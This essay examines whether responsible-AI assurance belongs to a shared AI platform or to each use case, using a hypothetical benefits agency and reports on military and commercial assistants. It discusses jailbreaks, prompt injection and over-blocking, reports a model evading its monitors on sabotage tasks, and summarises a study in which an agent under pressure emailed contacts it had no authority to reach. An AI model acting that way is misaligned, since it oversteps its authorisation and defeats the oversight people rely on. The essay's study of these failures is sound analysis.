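# Assuring Responsible AI at the Level of the Platform and of the Use Case

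## What are a platform and a use case, and what does it mean to assure each?

AI assurance means using evidence and argument to give people justified confidence that an AI system meets stated requirements. According to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), assurance began in accountancy and was adapted for cyber security and quality management before it was applied to AI. Early AI assurance dealt mostly with systems that did one job, such as matching faces or estimating an offender's risk of reoffending. Many organisations now buy one general-purpose assistant, built on a large language model, for all their staff to use in whatever work they find for it. These organisations can gather evidence about the assistant itself or about each use of it, but neither kind of evidence replaces the other.

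*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) explains why older systems were easier to assure. To build a face matcher, a developer had to define the task, collect labelled examples and count errors, and this work produced much of the safety evidence. A general-purpose model has no predefined task. The same model that drafts an email can summarise a witness statement or sort child-protection referrals by urgency. Each new application takes about as much effort as writing a prompt, and nobody has to measure anything first. Assurance therefore becomes optional work that someone must decide to fund.

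### From the model to the use case

The model is the trained AI before anyone builds it into a product. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found definitions of "AI model" sparse and often derivative. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement for computing with them). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced in *AI Act Documents*) makes much the same distinction, describing models as components that need additions, such as a user interface, to become systems.

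A platform is an AI system that an organisation offers to many users for many purposes. It consists of one or more models and the filters, access rules, logging and connected tools around them. The nearest legal term is "general-purpose AI system", which the AI Act defines as a system that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes (European Commission, *Article 3*). One example is GenAI.mil, the US defence department's internal AI service, which opened with Google's Gemini products. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) puts its users at 1.5 million by June 2026.

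An application narrows a platform to a particular task. For example, a developer might write fixed instructions for summarising medical letters, connect the model to the case files and put a button on a caseworker's screen. A use case is a specific scenario in which people use AI for a stated purpose, with stated effects on other people. It sits at the top of the stack and includes much that is not software, such as the caseworker's deadline and the law that governs the decision. A use case does not require an application. Anyone with a chat window can paste in a letter and ask for a summary, and this creates a use case even if the organisation has no record of it.

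A benefits agency might give all its staff one general-purpose assistant. Some use it to draft internal memos. Others use it to summarise the medical evidence on a disability claim, perhaps sixty pages of doctors' letters, and pass the summary to the officer who decides the claim. Both uses have the same login, filters and logs, but an error in a summary can do more harm. A colleague will probably ask about a point missing from a memo. But if a summary leaves out a specialist's note that the claimant cannot walk more than fifty metres, the officer may refuse someone who was entitled to the money, and neither the officer nor the claimant will have any sign that the note is missing.

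Government agencies are aware of the difference. Services Australia, which pays the country's benefits, states publicly that "We do not use AI to process claims" and that humans make the final decisions. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) found similar assurances throughout the social services, but little detail on how the human check works, such as how often a reviewer intervenes. It is also unclear whether "process" covers preparing the evidence, as when an officer reads an AI summary before deciding a claim.

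### Claim, argument and evidence

NIST, the US standards agency, defines assurance in its glossary as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved", and notes that people typically obtain it relative to a set of specific claims. Assuring "the assistant" therefore requires someone to state what is supposed to be true of it. The document that sets this out is an assurance case, which according to NIST's *assurance case* entry contains a top-level claim, systematic argument, the underlying evidence, and explicit assumptions. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), also treats claim, argument and evidence as the essential concepts. However, the scope statement for its final draft excludes assurance for services that someone operates and manages on an ongoing basis. A hosted AI platform is such a service,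 because its provider can replace the model or retune the filters while people are using it, so the vocabulary is easier to apply to AI platforms than the procedures are.

One claim about the platform might be that its filter blocks 99% of requests for a defined class of dangerous content. The evidence is a test in which engineers send the filter several thousand such requests and count how many get through. The argument from that count to the claim requires showing that the test requests resemble what users really send, that no route to the model bypasses the filter, and that the version tested is the version in service. If those things are true, the claim holds for every user on the platform, including memo writers and claims staff, and checking it doesn't require knowing what either group is doing.

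Now take a claim about a use: the agency does not wrongly refuse claimants because of an AI summary. To support it, someone has to compare summaries with the full medical files, find out whether officers notice when a fact is missing, and work out how often a missing fact changes the result. Suppose the agency decides 100,000 claims a year with the help of summaries, 2% of the summaries omit a fact that matters, officers notice half of those gaps, and one unnoticed gap in four turns an award into a refusal. Then

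100,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 250

people a year lose money they are owed. These are made-up figures, but the filter's 99% would appear nowhere in the calculation whatever the real ones were. A summary that omits a sentence from a doctor's letter contains nothing for a content filter to block. Even the 2% is not a fact about the platform alone, since it depends on how long and how disorderly the agency's files are.

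Average accuracy can also hide what happens to individuals. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to sort 1,200 questions from the British parliament's Prime Minister's Questions into 21 policy topics, with eight reasonable set-ups that differed in such things as the prompt and the output format. Accuracy against human coders' labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups agreed with one another but disagreed with the human coders, so a consistent label was not necessarily correct. We can't infer much about a benefits agency from these percentages, because GPT-4o is an old model and topic labels are not medical evidence. But the gap between average and individual results is a more general problem, and it matters for benefits because each claimant depends on the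 result in their own case.

### What "responsible" covers

"Responsible AI" is a looser term than assurance. The UK government uses five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Most lists also include lawfulness and privacy. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which measures how countries govern AI, uses the term to cover institutions, oversight, accountability and public participation as well as technical safeguards.

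The meaning of "Responsible AI" can depend on the institution using the term. The US defence department has treated Responsible AI as the way it puts its ethical principles into practice. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the audit office of the US Congress, records that the department's January 2026 strategy tied the term to models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. When an organisation announces that it has "assured responsible AI", the public therefore learns very little unless the organisation also lists the claims it has assured.

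Some of the usual requirements concern how a system behaves in general, while others make no sense without a particular person or decision in view. For the benefits agency they divide roughly like this:

| Requirement | What it means at the benefits agency | Concerns a particular person or decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The assistant withstands attack and does not produce dangerous content | Mostly no |
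| Privacy | Outsiders cannot reach the data; staff have lawful grounds for entering this claimant's records | No for the security, yes for the grounds |
| Fairness | Claimants with the same entitlement get the same result, whatever their illness or first language | Yes |
| Lawfulness | The officer weighs the evidence that benefits law requires | Yes |
| Accountability | An identifiable official answers for the refusal | Yes |
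| Redress | The claimant can find out what part the summary played, and contest the refusal | Yes |

The two levels overlap somewhat. Relins and Birks point out that learned bias is a disposition of the model and is present in every product that contains the model, so a test of the platform can detect some unfairness before anyone has chosen a use. Whether that bias changes who gets a disability payment still depends on the agency's officers and files. A provider could not establish most of what is in the table without knowing that the claimants exist.

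### Secure the platform, or assess the use

There are two broad views of what an organisation should do about this. The first is that it should secure the platform once and then let people use it. Offices treat email and word processors this way. They secure the software, train the staff and hold them to the rules that already govern their work, without assessing each use. For example, an officer who decides disability claims has the same legal duties even if a machine wrote the summary. Central safeguards also cover uses that nobody has reported, which an assessment cannot. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University is critical of this approach but reports its supporters' reasoning fairly. They argue that measures taken during training and release can reduce the risk from downstream uses, especially deliberate misuse, and that the developer can deal most efficiently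 with outputs that are harmful in themselves.

GenAI.mil comes close to this view in practice. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) presented a custom ChatGPT, with "proper safeguards", for a secure platform serving 3 million civilian and military personnel. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that in August of that year, after months of security testing, the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its list of tools approved for unclassified work. The approval covered the tool and a class of information, without specifying the tasks it could be used for.

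The opposing view is that an organisation has assured nothing until it has assessed the use. Safety engineers have traditionally worked this way. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of self-driving cars, which engineers assess against particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. They call this "downstream" safety, and contrast it with "upstream" work on what a general model might do anywhere, such as explain how to make a bomb. On this view, the comparison with a word processor fails because a word processor leaves the officer to read the doctors' letters, whereas a summary replaces that reading, and the officer's signature does not make up for it. Yorke argues that in public bodies generally, somebody must justify relying on the AI's account even if a human makes the final decision. Relins and Birks go furthest and want police forces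 to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until adequate evidence exists.

Few people hold either view without qualification. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, a well-known statement of the case for context, allows exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, places some safety measures at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. The UK government recommends fewer assurance techniques for low-risk uses and a more robust combination for high-risk ones. That is sensible advice, and it partly supports the case for assessing each use, since somebody has to look at a use, at least briefly, to know that its risk is low.

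An organisation can spread the cost of one platform assessment over every user, but it must pay for each use-case assessment separately. The US defence department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, according to GAO, while any of the 1.5 million people on GenAI.mil can begin a new use by typing a sentence. No plausible budget would cover a full assessment of every such use, so people who want use-level assurance need a way to choose which uses to examine.

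The speed of deployment supports the same conclusion. DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site, reported that the Pentagon put GenAI.mil on the desktops of almost its entire workforce before releasing comprehensive guides or formal training, though it had banned uploading personal data. Some staff worried about privacy and safety, while others were already using it for tasks down to the tactical level. An agency that assessed every use before release would have delayed the memo writers for no good reason, but without any assessment the disability summaries could have begun on the first morning.

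Blame can also be hard to assign. When the agency wrongly refuses a claimant, the officer can point to the summary, the agency to the security approval, and the provider to the terms of service. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* describes the roles of infrastructure provider, model developer, deployer and end user as often "blended and blurred", because one company may fill several of them. Courts have still had to decide who is responsible. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues discuss, over a chatbot application called AlienChat, the court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material and did not fault the underlying model, because it found that system-level components added by the developers had elicited the content.

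Rule-makers divide the work of checking AI systems differently. The AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it under its own authority. Yorke compared 37 UK and EU policy documents and found that the UK documents emphasise public bodies checking their own use of AI, whereas the EU places substantial testing duties on providers. Under both regimes, the organisations doing the checking decide much of what to measure and how good a result has to be.

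## What do safeguards built into a platform do, and what can they guarantee?

The organisation that runs a platform can put safeguards at many points, from the training of the model to the closing of a user's account. Each one works from different information, which limits what anyone can claim for it. Seven kinds are common:

| Safeguard | Information it works from | What it acts on | Usual evidence |
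|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The conversation, plus anything the platform adds to it | The model's own answer | Share of safe answers in difficult test conversations |
| Operator instructions | The same conversation | How the model behaves in one application | Share of attempts to override the instructions that fail |
| Input and output filters | The request and the answer | Whether the answer reaches the user | Rates of missed harmful requests and of false alarms |
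| Access and tool permissions | The user's identity, role and account | Which models, data and tools the user can reach | Settings, access reviews, attempts to get in without permission |
| Logging and misuse monitoring | Many conversations over time | Alerts, paused tasks, investigations | Detection rates in exercises, cases found |
| Usage policy and account enforcement | Stated purpose, account history, outside reports | The account | Published rules, reports of suspensions |
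| Security authorisation | The design and configuration of the hosting system | Whether the service may run with a given class of data | Audits, penetration tests, an official's signed decision |

### How the safeguards work

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests and to handle sensitive ones with care. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes how the company tested this training. OpenAI built test conversations around cases that its existing models had handled poorly, ran Astra without the platform's other safeguards, and counted how often its answers stayed within policy. Because the company chose hard cases, it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. An agency therefore can't use them to predict how often its staff will get a bad answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the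 model refused 91.5% of a separate set of adversarial cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Training teaches the model to rank instructions from the operator, who builds an application on the model, above what the user types. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. This figure measures how reliably the model obeys, but the result also depends on the quality of the instruction. If a benefits agency tells its assistant to summarise every medical file in 300 words, the assistant may omit a specialist's note because it obeys the limit. The model must also ignore instructions planted in documents that other people wrote, such as letters sent to the agency. On that test Astra reached 99.79%, up from 96.23% for its predecessor.

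Filters, which developers usually call classifiers, are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers around Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026 and has since updated. When a classifier fires, the platform sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic sets the classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests a safety margin. Because of this margin, someone who gets slightly past a classifier usually reaches only harmless material. The company writes the rules for its biology classifier in a document, prepares training examples from it and retrains the classifier when the rules change.

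Permissions depend on who the user is. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, gives verified security professionals three tiers of access to capabilities that the company otherwise restricts. Administrators assign the tiers to roles or workspaces, and the two most permissive are limited to 75 and 25 users. Permissions are relatively easy to check, since an officer either can or can't open a claimant's file through the assistant.

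According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the most sophisticated misuse can involve tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each interaction and then discards it will miss the pattern. Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5 for this reason. Customers in regulated industries found retention difficult, so Anthropic designed a system that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud storage and sends alerts to the customer's own reviewers. Logs can also help to reconstruct a wrongful refusal, but a 30-day log won't help a claimant who appeals after two months unless the agency kept its own copy.

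Monitoring increasingly covers the model's conduct as well as the user's. OpenAI checks Astra's reasoning and actions when the model uses tools, and automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. The evidence that this safeguard works is mixed. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes could on sabotage tasks, and the company says Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

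A usage policy prohibits certain uses, and the provider enforces it by restricting or closing accounts. Investigators can draw on more evidence than a filter can, because they can examine hundreds of requests together. In September 2026, McPhillips reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company had blocked multiple accounts and published five case studies. Such reports show that enforcement happens, but not what share of misuse it catches, because nobody knows the total.

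Security authorisation is an official's decision to let a system run with a stated class of information, after a review of its controls. The Pentagon, for example, has approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work. Reviewers typically look at encryption, access control, logging and the handling of known flaws. Companies rely on comparable audits. Anthropic accepts a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which covers information security management, as one proof of an applicant's security programme. For the benefits agency, an authorisation is good evidence that outsiders cannot read the medical files, but no evidence that a summary of those files is complete.

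None of this amounts to a guarantee in the everyday sense. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards. Test results are rates, and a good rate for one attempt can become a poor one over many. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops all of 100 attempts is

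0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

OpenAI accounts for this in some of its tests by counting a success only if the model withstands every attempt an attacker makes within a fixed budget. Combining safeguards also helps, for instance when monitoring leads the provider to close an account before the hundredth attempt. But the benefit depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same requests. Two filters that each miss 1% of harmful requests together miss 0.01% if their errors are independent, but 1% if they miss the same ones.

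Test results may also be too favourable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before. A few days after release, OpenAI added a caution to its Astra document that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Why build safeguards centrally?

Even imperfect safeguards have a large advantage when they are built into the platform, because they cover every user, including those whose uses nobody has reported, and repairs reach everyone at once. The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model, trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July,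 so individual customers did not have to design their own fixes. But every user lost the model for nearly three weeks, and the new classifier initially flagged more harmless coding requests for all of them.

Few deployers could do this work themselves. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch, and specialists at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new versions. A benefits agency has no staff who could judge whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, and hiring such staff at every agency would be wasteful.

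The agency does have to trust the provider's account of all this, and that account often lacks detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. They found much of the language too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. The scores cover only the published policies, so a company's actual safeguards could be better or worse. But a deployer citing a provider's policy as evidence should first check that it commits the provider to something specific.

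The case for central safeguards is strongest for harms that are unacceptable in almost any setting, above all help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. By August 2026 the concern was more definite. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the model could give a malicious actor significant help unavailable elsewhere. No legitimate use at the benefits agency requires such help, so the provider can withhold it without knowing what the agency does.

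### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay for AI Snake Oil is the best-known argument against expecting too much from this approach. It is mainly about misuse, and it starts from the point that the same text can be harmless or harmful depending on how people use it. A phishing email may look like an ordinary message about a work deadline. The malicious part is the web page or attachment that the email tries to trick the recipient into opening, and the model that wrote the email never receives that page or attachment.

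Their next premise is that the model generally lacks the facts that would settle the question. People with bad intentions can withhold those facts, and honest users often have no reason to mention them. For example, a model that receives an essay question cannot establish whether it is the user's homework.

Without those facts, the model has to treat harmful and harmless requests alike, and refusing both usually blocks too many legitimate uses. It would have to stop writing emails to avoid writing any phishing emails, and refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of never assisting a bioterrorist. Even a model that refused to produce falsehoods would not end disinformation, since Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

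They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, close to where the harm would occur. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They still want developers to test models aggressively, but as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, makes resilience the overarching approach to catastrophic risks.

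The 2024 essay allows some exceptions, including sexual images of children. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed intimate images made without consent as another, but withdrew the example in a footnote after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person in the picture consented. They added that refusing to generate any nudes may still be worthwhile, whereas refusing to write any emails would not be. The decision therefore depends on what users lose when a model refuses, as well as on the information available to the model.

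Cullen O'Keefe replied in May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He accepts a number of their points but rejects the general rule. He thinks choosing where to intervene takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements excluding either the model or its setting don't help.

A little arithmetic shows where each side is right. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the platform knows about it. Let H be the damage from answering a harmful request and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

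pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B/(B + H)

If H is ten times B, the platform should block only requests with more than about a 9% chance of being harmful, but if H is a million times B, the threshold falls to about one in a million. H should include only the damage that blocking would prevent, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor ask developers to assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools.

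O'Keefe's position holds where H is enormous, because the platform can then justify a refusal without knowing much about the context. Developments in biology have strengthened his case. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor could argue that the information a bioterrorist wanted was already online and that the laboratory work was the hard part. Two years later, Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and provide operational support on others. It launched the model with a block on almost all biology queries. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that certainty requires something close to a blanket refusal, but Anthropic decided that the added safety justified one in this case.

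Platforms also have more context than they did in 2024. OpenAI now combines safety signals from separate conversations, and Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. This weakens the premise that the model lacks the relevant facts, at least for services the provider hosts. But the extra facts are mostly about the user's behaviour on the platform, and don't include what happens to text once the user has copied it into an email or a benefits decision.

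For most office work, then, Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger case. The possible harm from one memo or summary is moderate, refusing such requests would be very disruptive, and the relevant facts lie outside the platform. They say less about honest mistakes than about misuse, but they accept that studying models is useful when people rely on flawed ones for medical or legal advice. That qualification also applies to the benefits agency. Before the provider knows who its customers are, it can measure a model's tendency to omit important facts, as it can with learned bias, but it can't measure how many people are wrongly refused benefits as a result.

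### What an average hides

Platform evidence often takes the form of one overall rate. Suppose use i makes up a share wᵢ of a platform's traffic and fails at the rate fᵢ. The platform's overall failure rate is

F = Σ wᵢfᵢ

None of the terms can be negative, so no single term can be larger than the total. This means that wᵢfᵢ ≤ F, and therefore

fᵢ ≤ F/wᵢ

When F is small, it only sets this upper limit on a particular use's failure rate. If the overall failure rate is 1%, a use that makes up half the traffic can fail at most 2% of the time, and one that makes up a tenth can fail up to 10% of the time. A use that makes up 1% of the traffic could fail every time without pushing the platform above its advertised rate.

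The agency's disability summaries might account for one request in a thousand. To be sure from F alone that no more than 2% of them omit an important fact, the agency would need an overall failure rate of

0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002

or one in 50,000. It would be far cheaper to test the summaries directly. A common statistical rule of thumb says that n random tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. To support the claim through the platform-wide rate, testers would need about 150,000 requests without a failure. If they sampled only summaries, they would need about 150.

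Fable 5 is a real example, involving diverted requests instead of failures. Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live*, a trade-site article from June 2026, relays an early company figure that the classifiers sent users to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. With an average near 5%, a group that accounted for 5% of sessions could be diverted every time, and biologists at launch were close to that. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* found a similar concentration in tests. With the safeguards on, Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, though someone who used it to draft memos might never have noticed a difference.

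Even a detailed breakdown by use would count only failures as the testers defined them. OpenAI's main safety measure counts answers that its policies disallow, so an incomplete summary would count as a success for every use.

### Why a guarantee may not carry over to a use

Sometimes the platform lacks information about the context. A caseworker short of time might upload only forty pages of a sixty-page medical file. The assistant could summarise those pages perfectly and still mislead the officer, because neither the model nor any filter has received the other twenty. Missing information can also force a provider to treat everyone alike. The June 2026 export controls required Anthropic to keep Fable 5 from foreign nationals, but the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well. Supplying the missing information reduces such problems.

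More information won't help if the platform applies the wrong standard. A summary that captures nineteen of twenty points may be excellent for preparing a memo but inadequate for deciding a disability claim, even if the platform has been told which task the summary is for. Providers can build in a few different standards. OpenAI, for instance, sets stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and romantic roleplay when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. It can do this because it has written a policy for teenagers, but it has no authority to decide how complete the evidence for a disability claim must be. Benefits law and the agency determine that.

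Harm can also arise in the surrounding process, even when every output is acceptable. Suppose the agency's summaries are accurate and meet its standard for completeness, but managers notice that officers are working faster and raise the daily quota. Officers no longer have time to open the original file, telephone a doctor or question a doubtful diagnosis, so wrongful refusals increase although the summaries are no worse. For this reason, *On the Meaning of AI Safety* treats safety as a property of the whole system, and therefore as inherently sensitive to context. A provider could inspect every summary on its platform and find nothing to fix, because the quota is causing the harm.

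*Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) gives two examples of harm from systems that met technical standards. Social media recommendation systems held people's attention, as their owners intended, but amplified polarisation and misinformation in the process. This example is convincing because the damage came from the systems' aim and the cumulative effect of many recommendations. The other example, a hiring system that ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges, is less convincing. A competent test of the rankings could have exposed that bias before any employer used the system, so it looks more like a gap in the technical standards than a harm that could be found only in the workplace.

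### Blocking legitimate work

Uniform safeguards also block legitimate work, partly because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches every dangerous request but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. It will block about 1,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Providers accept this when the danger is great enough, but it mainly affects people whose work resembles what the filter is designed to detect.

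*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, published by Understanding AI in June 2026, reported that the question "What is protein?" sent a user to a weaker model, although the same question soon got a normal response. In August Anthropic announced changes that cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in its tests, and it expected users to see far fewer of them when asking about symptoms or lab results. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. There was a reason for this caution. Vaccine researchers may need to grow the pathogen they are trying to protect people against, and a request for help with that can look the same whoever sends it.

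The safeguards can also affect people outside science. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its extra checks might occasionally slow or stop legitimate tasks that did not appear directly related to cybersecurity, including long-running agent tasks. At the benefits agency, some medical files describe overdoses, poisonings or violence. If a filter sent those files to a weaker model, those claimants might get poorer summaries than claimants with back pain. The safeguard would then have created a fairness problem while working as intended, and the agency could discover it only by comparing results for different kinds of claimant.

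It would be even harder to discover if the platform gave no notice. Anthropic originally planned to reduce the quality of Fable 5's answers to some requests about developing advanced AI models without telling the user. After an outcry from researchers, it announced within about a day that it would openly switch those users to another model instead. Visible switching is much better for assurance because an agency that sees a notice can record which model wrote a summary and check whether its earlier tests covered that model. A silent reduction could make those tests worthless without the agency realising.

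Providers have mostly responded to over-blocking by asking more about who their users are. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report already described how the company vetted some users by hand to exempt them from certain classifiers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for beneficial research, and the program offers selected institutions a less restricted service. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program asks for still more detail, because the company has had to start assessing use cases to relax a platform-wide rule safely. A security firm that wants to use Claude in client work must apply separately for each service or product, explain how it operates, and state who controls the model and what the clients receive.

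## What happens when the same model is tested in different uses?

Researchers can test how far results about a model carry over from one use to another by keeping the model fixed and changing its instructions, users or subject matter. They can also give different models the same tasks to see how much the results depend on the choice of platform. Researchers have run both kinds of experiment, though most are small or use simulated workplaces.

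### One scaffold, three models

Most public evidence about models comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that such evidence can't by itself support claims about a deployed system. They write the system's behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

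Here M is the trained model, S is the scaffold (the instructions, memory, tools and interface around the model), and C is the context, including the users, the subject and the arrangements for oversight. In a hypothetical example, two medical services use the same model. The first passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model, while the second makes the model ask about the patient's history and allergies before it answers. The two services will behave differently, but testing the model alone can't reveal the difference.

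To find out what existing tests measure, the team had two outside coders examine 16 benchmarks. The coders scored each one from 0 to 2 on eight features of how a system works with its user, and agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. No benchmark scored above zero for measuring verification support, meaning features such as citations or lists of assumptions that help a user check an answer. The scoring was strict. One coder wanted to give partial credit to HELM, a broad benchmark that includes measures of explanation, but its final score was zero because those measures serve researchers more than users. The team also chose the benchmarks for their relevance, so other tests may do better. The gap still matters to organizations like the benefits agency, where an officer can check a summary much faster if it gives page numbers.

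The audit can't show whether the missing measurements would change anyone's conclusions, so the team also ran an experiment. They wrote 15 questions on medical, legal and technical subjects, and left important details out of 12 of them. Three models answered every question under four scaffolds, which produced 180 transcripts. Coders who did not know which scaffold lay behind a transcript then scored its verification support from 0 to 2. These are the averages for the 12 incomplete questions:

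| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State uncertainty, assumptions and ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last scaffold includes a direct request for verification support. With it, Claude scored the maximum on all 12 questions and GPT-4o's score did not change. Llama scored lower with it than without it, although its differences across scaffolds could be chance (p = 0.063). A buyer would have picked Llama after comparing the models as plain chatbots, but Claude after comparing them under the last scaffold. An organisation that adds a "help staff check your work" instruction to its platform would therefore have to retest it whenever the provider changes the model.

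Each average covers only 12 transcripts, so the smaller differences mean little. The coders also rescored every transcript after discussing their disagreements and tightening the definitions. No users took part, so the scores describe what the answers contained, not whether users would have checked them. The paper also includes an illustrative conversation, from outside the blinded test, in which GPT-4o gets the top score with the last scaffold. If that example is realistic, GPT-4o can respond to the scaffold at least sometimes, and "no effect" may be too strong.

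Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose that evidence from a lower level, such as a test of the model's answers, sets an upper bound on what holds at a higher level. Their own results contradict this, since Claude scored 0.42 as a plain chatbot and 2.00 with the right instructions. A test of the bare model can therefore underestimate as well as overestimate how well the model does in a particular use.

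### Instructions that leave out the purpose

A scaffold can also fail because nobody has written down what the system is for. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) tested this with an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks) at a fictional Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff. The agent's job was to email quarterly results to clients. Recipients had to be existing clients, count as professional investors and have agreed to marketing. Only 14 of the 415 contacts in the database used for the main comparison met all three conditions.

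One version of the agent's instructions stated the conditions in a sentence, while the other said only that the agent "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting". Both versions used the same model and data, and in both a simulated manager then complained up to six times that the emails were reaching too few people, but never told the agent to ignore a rule.

Voroshilov measured compliance from a log of the agent's searches and emails. A run counted as a breach if the agent widened its search beyond the authorised group and then emailed people outside it. Voroshilov treated contacts with contradictory records as ineligible, because a real firm would have to prove their consent, and counted errors caused by those records separately. Even without pressure, the agent sent between one and five emails per run to people whose duplicate records disagreed, and no change to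 its instructions would have repaired the records.

The agent breached the conditions in 4 of 15 runs when they were stated and in 13 of 15 when the instructions were vague. The abstract gives the first figure as 2 of 15, but that comes from a milder test with three complaints. In every run of both versions, the agent at least searched for people it had no authority to contact. Counting only emails would have missed most of these searches in the version with stated conditions.

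The worst run reached 220 people. According to the paper, 94% of them had not demonstrably agreed to marketing, but its own count of such people is 131, or 60%. The 94% figure is close to the share who failed at least one of the three conditions. Each email was accurate and well written, so a reviewer who read only the emails would have had no reason to object.

The firm's records affected which rule the agent broke. In the main database, the agent ignored the investor classification, which expanded the list from 14 people to 94, but respected consent. In another database, ignoring the classification would have produced only 19 names, and the agent ignored consent in all 15 runs. Ignoring consent in the main database would have produced 140 names, so the agent may have held back there because it treated consent as the more serious rule. Voroshilov's conclusion that legal weight played no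 part in these choices therefore doesn't follow. Either way, the same agent with the same instructions could break different rules at two firms.

The study concludes more broadly that deployment practice matters more than the choice of model. It gives good evidence that practice matters, but hardly any that it matters more than the model. Every run in the main study used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The only other runs were two shortened ones on GPT-4o, which both had vague instructions and went wrong in the same way. The study did not test a second model with the conditions stated. Voroshilov also scored the breaches alone and has a commercial interest in AI governance advice, though the code and logs are public.

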